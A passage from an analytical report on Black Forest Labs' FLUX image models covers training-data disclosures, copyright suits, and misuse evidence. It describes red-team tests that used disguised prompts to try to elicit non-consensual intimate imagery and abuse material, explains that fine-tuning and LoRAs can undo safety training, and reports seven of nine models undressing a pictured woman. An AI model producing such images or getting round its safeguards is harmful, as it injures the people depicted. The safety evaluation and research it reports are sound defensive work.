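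The argument about transparency is weaker. Researchers can test downloaded weights for bias or unsafe behaviour, but the weights don't come with a record of the training images. Critics therefore object to calling such models open source. *FLUX* (2026), an entry in the European Open Source AI Index, a database supported by the Dutch Research Council, reports finding no training code, list of data sources or information on the training hardware for FLUX.2 [dev]. It cites a blog post but found no scientific paper. The weights are on the platform Hugging Face, where users have to request access, and a model card covers how to run the model, its risks and its licence.

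The index also notes that the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, hasn't approved this one. The licence bans commercial use, which the initiative's definition of open source doesn't allow. FLUX.2 [klein] 4B has no such ban, but Black Forest Labs hasn't published its training data either. The company's usual term for its models, "open weights", is accurate, but Rombach's "open models" and "open technology" suggest more than the company provides.

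Without the data and training code, outsiders can't reproduce FLUX.2 [dev] or check whose pictures it learned from.

### What went into FLUX 3

Two laws require Black Forest Labs to disclose information about its training data. To comply with California's law, the company published a three-paragraph *Training Data Disclosure* (2026). It describes a "proprietary mix" of data from third parties, paid contractors, users and AI models, which the company has collected since about 2024, but doesn't name any supplier or dataset.

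The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish more detail about their training data, using a set form. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, this applies even to models under free and open-source licences. The Commission could impose fines only from 2 August 2026, according to *AI Regulation Places Obligations on Providers* (2025) by Hamburg's data protection authority. Black Forest Labs dated its summary for FLUX 3 one day earlier, on 1 August 2026.

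Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) reports more than 1 billion images and more than 1 million hours of video. Both are the top bracket on the form, so the real amounts could be many times larger. The summary also reports 10,000 to 1 million hours of separate audio and 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text.

The company bought or licensed some of this material from rights holders and obtained more from other private suppliers under confidential agreements. It names none of them. It also used publicly available datasets, but gives only one example, a collection of first-person video called Egocentric-100K.

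The form has a field for listing large public datasets, meaning any that supplies over 3 per cent of the public data of its type. Black Forest Labs wrote "N/a". If that means there were none, its public images must come from at least 34 datasets, and so must its public video, because 33 datasets of 3 per cent each would supply only 99 per cent.

The company also ticked "No" when asked whether it, or anyone acting for it, had used crawlers, which collect material from websites automatically. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers who take training data from online sources must list the websites that supplied the most. Because Black Forest Labs reported no crawling, it had no such list to give the public, even if its suppliers had copied their pictures from the web. The company says it consults an American list of piracy markets when deciding which websites' data to exclude, so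 some of the material probably did come from the web.

Black Forest Labs may also have used API customers' prompts and images to improve FLUX 3, unless those customers opted out. It trained the model partly on images and video generated by its earlier and internal FLUX models, so images used to train FLUX.1 may have influenced FLUX 3 indirectly.

Finally, the company says it has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories of this voluntary code promise, among other things, to respect rights holders' decisions to reserve their works from text and data mining, the automated analysis that includes AI training. Asked on the form what it did to respect such reservations, the company answers only that its suppliers "implement a variety of measures to comply with applicable laws", which is too vague for a rights holder to check.

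The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, graded the summary three days after its date, giving it 76 per cent (a B) for transparency and 59 per cent (a C) for usefulness. Private data sources scored only 36 per cent for completeness, and the section on data processing, which includes the answer about reservations, scored 22 per cent for usefulness. Part of the problem is the Commission's form for the summary. When the Commission published the form, the advocacy group Open Future warned in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) that it might not deliver the promised accountability.

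### What a photographer could find out

Suppose a photographer in Hamburg wants to know whether FLUX 3 was trained on her pictures. She can learn from the summary that the company used over a billion images, denies crawling her website, and has an office in Freiburg she can write to. If she sells through a picture agency, she has a reason to ask whether it licenses images for AI training.

A photographer can't learn whether her pictures were among the billion training images. She doesn't know which suppliers to ask, whether any of them copied her website, or whether they respected its notice reserving her rights. A client might also have uploaded one of her photographs to the API for editing. The client, as the API customer, holds the right to opt out, so the picture could have entered the training data without her knowledge.

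According to an August 2026 report by German public radio, the founders denied using data from LAION, whose collection of image links was used to train Stable Diffusion, but wouldn't name their sources. The EU summary is consistent with the denial, since a collection as large as LAION's would normally belong in its list of large public datasets. But a private supplier could still have sold the company many of the same pictures.

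Neither Black Forest Labs' disclosures nor the press coverage of its releases and funding mentions a copyright suit against the company. This is only weak evidence that there is none, and the company's secrecy about the sources of its training data makes it hard for photographers to know whether they have a case.

The German case law on copyright and AI training data comes from suits against other defendants. In 2024 a Hamburg court dismissed a photographer's suit against LAION, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *German Court Says LAION Didn’t Violate Copyrights*. The court relied on an exception for scientific research. A commercial developer would normally have to rely on the general exception for text and data mining, which doesn't apply to works whose owners have validly reserved their rights.

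In September 2026 a photographer's case about AI training came before the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training* (2026). Such cases matter to Black Forest Labs even if it didn't crawl the web itself, because a company that buys pictures in bulk depends on its suppliers having copied them lawfully.

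## What safety tests and studies of use show about misuse

### FLUX.1 in Grok

The first public controversy over FLUX began within weeks of Black Forest Labs' launch, when xAI added FLUX.1 to its chatbot Grok in August 2024. Paying subscribers could use Grok on the social network X. *This tiny startup is helping Musk's Grok with image generation* (Metz, 2024) described realistic pictures of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris smoking marijuana together, and of cartoon characters such as Mickey Mouse with guns. Quartz reported that Grok was flooding X with deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images of identifiable people.

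Grok, xAI's chatbot, refused some sexual and violent requests. The refusals were chat messages citing a policy against explicit content, so the chatbot probably stopped these requests before they reached the image model. Neither X nor Black Forest Labs answered Bloomberg's questions, and it is unclear who set the limits or whether Black Forest Labs had any influence over them.

xAI soon moved to an image model of its own. In April 2025 Sifted reported that it was no longer working with Black Forest Labs. The episode is good evidence of how permissive Grok was in 2024 but weak evidence about FLUX in particular, since most capable image generators can draw a famous politician unless someone prevents it.

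### The company's safeguards

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes what the company does to prevent misuse. It focuses on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent.

Before training a model, Black Forest Labs removes several categories of nude and pornographic pictures from the data, along with known child sexual abuse material. A model trained on little of this material should be worse at producing it. The company identifies known abuse images with help from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British child protection charity it joined in March 2025. Membership gave it access to a list of more than 2.7 million digital fingerprints of such images, according to IWF (2025). The list doesn't include images that nobody has yet reported and recorded,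 and the company joined too late to use it on the training data for the original FLUX.1.

After the main training, the company fine-tunes the model in several rounds to suppress certain concepts, both in images generated from text and in edits to uploaded photographs.

Black Forest Labs runs filters for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm on its own servers, and labels images with C2PA data. It has an arrangement for reporting to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. Downloaded models come with filter software. The licences for the most capable open-weight models require users to run filters, but the Apache licence on the smallest FLUX.2 models does not.

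After releasing a model, the company looks for signs of misuse, sends takedown requests to websites and businesses, and sometimes bans users. It gives no figures for takedown requests or bans.

Only the training-data filtering and the safety fine-tuning affect the model's weights. Someone running FLUX at home can leave out the content filter and the C2PA label, so the safety of a downloaded model depends heavily on how well the data filtering and fine-tuning work.

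### The Cinder test

Black Forest Labs commissioned an outside firm, Cinder, to red-team its models, and presumably paid for the work. Cinder's testers tried to make the models produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They tested all five open-weight FLUX.2 models: [dev], and the base and distilled versions of [klein] in both sizes. They also tested earlier checkpoints (copies of a model saved during its development) and ran the same evaluation on other companies' open-weight models.

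The test used about 3,800 prompts. Some asked for a forbidden image directly, while others disguised the request or approached it indirectly. To test editing, the testers also supplied pictures for the model to alter or combine. Human reviewers then classified the results. To decide whether an image was potential non-consensual intimate imagery, they considered whether the person was undressed and still identifiable.

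Black Forest Labs reports that its five models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Safety fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 per cent compared with earlier checkpoints. The [klein] models, which the company expects to spread most widely, did best.

A reduction of 77 per cent still leaves almost a quarter of the original vulnerabilities. The company also published the failure rates only relative to the worst model in the test, Hunyuan Image 3.0. Suppose a FLUX model failed a tenth as often as that model. It would produce a forbidden image about 50 times in 1,000 attempts if Hunyuan failed on half of all prompts, but about 5 times if Hunyuan failed on 5 per cent. A company deciding whether to build on FLUX could not tell from the published comparison which rate was correct.

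The comparison between companies is also a little uneven, because Cinder tested some models on both generating and editing images, and tested models that can do only one of these on that task alone. Black Forest Labs used the results to decide what to release, so it had a practical reason to want an honest test, but it also chose which results to publish.

Cinder's results, published in February 2026, apply only to FLUX.2. Black Forest Labs trained FLUX 3 Image Klein with a different method, so the results don't show how safe that model is.

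### Deepfake variants on Civitai and Hugging Face

Cinder tested the models as Black Forest Labs made them, but many people use versions modified by others. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt studied these variants at the Oxford Internet Institute for *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025). At the time, Hawkins also worked for Google DeepMind, which develops competing image models.

The researchers first looked at Civitai, a website where people share fine-tuned image models. Between November 2022 and December 2024, users uploaded 34,439 models with the tag "Celebrity", and people downloaded them almost 15 million times. These models make up nearly all of the almost 35,000 deepfake variants that the study reports. Four in five were LoRAs, and many uploaders reported using as few as 20 photographs of a person.

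Some of the targets were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one model, but a few were very active, including one who had shared 975.

Uploads of deepfake models jumped in August 2024, the month FLUX.1 came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Hawkins and colleagues think FLUX made these models easier to produce. The timing supports them, but the count doesn't separate models built on FLUX from those built on other base models. All the uploads in the first 21 months predate FLUX, so they must have been built on something else.

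A second, smaller sample does allow a comparison. It contains 15,349 variants from Civitai and Hugging Face whose names mentioned Flux or Stable Diffusion, excluding those with few downloads. The researchers judged from names and descriptions whether each variant was meant to depict a real person, and from the name alone whether it was openly sexual.

| | FLUX | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 4,358 | 10,991 |
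| Deepfake variants | 1,271 (29%) | 810 (7%) |
| Deepfake variants depicting women | 1,233 (97%) | 773 (95%) |
| Openly sexual variants | 208 (5%) | 411 (4%) |
| Both deepfake and openly sexual | 130 | 127 |
| Downloads of deepfake variants on Civitai | 721,705 | 759,049 |

FLUX variants were about four times as likely as Stable Diffusion variants to be made for deepfakes. By December 2024, 44 per cent of the FLUX LoRAs on Civitai were for deepfakes. FLUX variants also drew nearly as many downloads on Civitai in five months as Stable Diffusion variants had in two years. Across both families, 96 per cent of the deepfake variants depicted women.

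Only about a tenth of the FLUX deepfake variants were openly sexual. The number that people used for sexual images could be much higher, because Civitai already banned sexual depictions of real people and uploaders had a reason to hide that purpose. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they can't tell what people made with the downloads. The 29 per cent can't be applied to the larger total either, because the second sample includes only 1,884 deepfake variants from Civitai, and FLUX users may have been more likely to put the base model in the variant's name.

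Civitai let users post "bounties", offers of payment for a particular model or image. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025 and found that 323 were requests for deepfakes, mostly of famous women.

### After Civitai's ban

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* describes pressure from payment processors, and Civitai also cited new regulation in the United States and Europe. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before removing the models, and users organised to save them. By July they had re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

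Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual content made without consent. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that its journalists sent the company links to models they had found on the site. Hugging Face removed some, left others up and didn't ban the main uploaders.

Later searches suggest that such models are still available. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that more than 29,000 models on the two sites matched terms associated with non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. That figure probably includes lawful models, since one of the terms was "realistic". *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, gives a better idea of FLUX's role. FLUX was the base of 29.5 per cent of the LoRAs that users shared there, second to Stable Diffusion XL at 35.9 per cent.

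Almost all the sexual models in the 4chan study were available through a single public archive. Of the models users shared through it, 63 per cent had disappeared at least once from the site that first hosted them, but people could still download them. Takedown requests, one of Black Forest Labs' safeguards, may therefore make a model harder to find without removing it from circulation. The researchers recommend that platforms check models before publishing them.

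### Undressing tools on Hugging Face

Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, free web pages where visitors can try a model in their browser without downloading anything. *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin's (2026) study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined these pages.

On 25 June 2026 the researchers collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3 per cent showed signs of checking the output, and none checked the user's text or pictures. Most of those that did check used a filter that Ommer's group had published for Stable Diffusion.

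Next, the researchers took nine models that powered leading image-editing Spaces and asked each to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven complied with a single plain request that used no tricks. The text of the report doesn't name the models, so the result can't be attributed to FLUX or its competitors.

The researchers also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but returned only an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different submissions. A language model that can also read images classified 73 per cent of the submissions as sexual, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83 per cent (roughly 650) sought to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7 per cent (roughly 50) concerned a minor. Few of the people in the pictures were recognisable public figures, though the researchers couldn't always tell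 whether a person was real.

Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73 per cent a lower bound because they didn't advertise their Spaces for sexual use, but there are reasons to doubt this. To protect privacy, they stored nothing that identified users, so they can't say how many people made the requests. Someone who received an error may have tried again in different words, adding several entries. Hugging Face may also attract people whose requests ChatGPT or Gemini has refused. The experiment shows substantial demand on that platform but can't measure what share of all image editing is abusive.

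Before publishing *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics researchers shared their findings with Hugging Face. In August, an update to the project page described a prototype that automatically identifies Spaces (apps hosted on Hugging Face) that can produce non-consensual intimate imagery. If the prototype works reliably, Hugging Face could find such tools without waiting for complaints.

### Original and modified models

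FLUX can do well in Cinder's test and still be popular for deepfakes. Cinder tested unmodified FLUX.2 models, while Hawkins and colleagues counted modified versions of FLUX.1, an earlier generation. Safety fine-tuning can make a model bad at producing a certain kind of image, but a user can fine-tune it again to produce those images. With a LoRA, the model can also reproduce the face of a person who never appeared in the original training data.

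Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the Cinder test "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", but says its safeguards should raise the expertise, data and computing power that an abuser needs. This is plausible, since a model trained on few nude pictures has more to learn than one trained on many. But once one person has trained a LoRA and put it online, everyone else can use it with little effort.

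At least one person seems to have made a sexual LoRA for a FLUX.2 model. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored for harmful services, cites one from Civitai labelled for [klein] 9B, one of the models Cinder had tested. The label doesn't show whether the LoRA depicts a real person, how well it works or how hard it was to make. To test the company's claim directly, researchers could fine-tune FLUX.2 and a competing model with the same data and computing budget, then use Cinder's existing prompts to compare how readily each produces forbidden images.

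The company also expects other businesses that deploy its models to moderate their use, and it reports that standard moderation of this kind can nearly eliminate the remaining vulnerabilities. That may be true, but Bouchaud and Semenzin found hardly any such moderation in popular Spaces. Safeguards in the weights matter more if deployers rarely add their own.

### The EU's ban on nudification apps

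Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems for creating sexual or intimate images of people without their consent. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, the ban also covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material and systems without reasonable safeguards against non-consensual intimate images. It applies to companies that develop these systems and to users who create such images of real people.

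The clearest target is the provider of an app that offers to undress people. Black Forest Labs' API and website probably need reasonable safeguards too, and the company already runs filters there. It is less clear how the rules apply to its downloadable weights. The AI Act treats a model on its own as a component, which becomes an AI system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. On that reading, a person who builds an undressing app with FLUX is responsible for it, and Black Forest Labs may not be. But the company also publishes code for running its models, which makes the boundary between model and system less clear.

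Stan (2026) argues in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that the ban is misdirected because it targets apps, while the tools are available further upstream on Hugging Face. This argument is more convincing for model files than for Spaces. A Space where visitors upload a photograph and press a button works much like an app, so the ban may well cover it. It is less clear whether the person who built the Space or Hugging Face, which runs it on its own servers, would be responsible. A LoRA file has no interface, so it may fall outside the ban even if its only purpose is to make sexual images of one particular woman.
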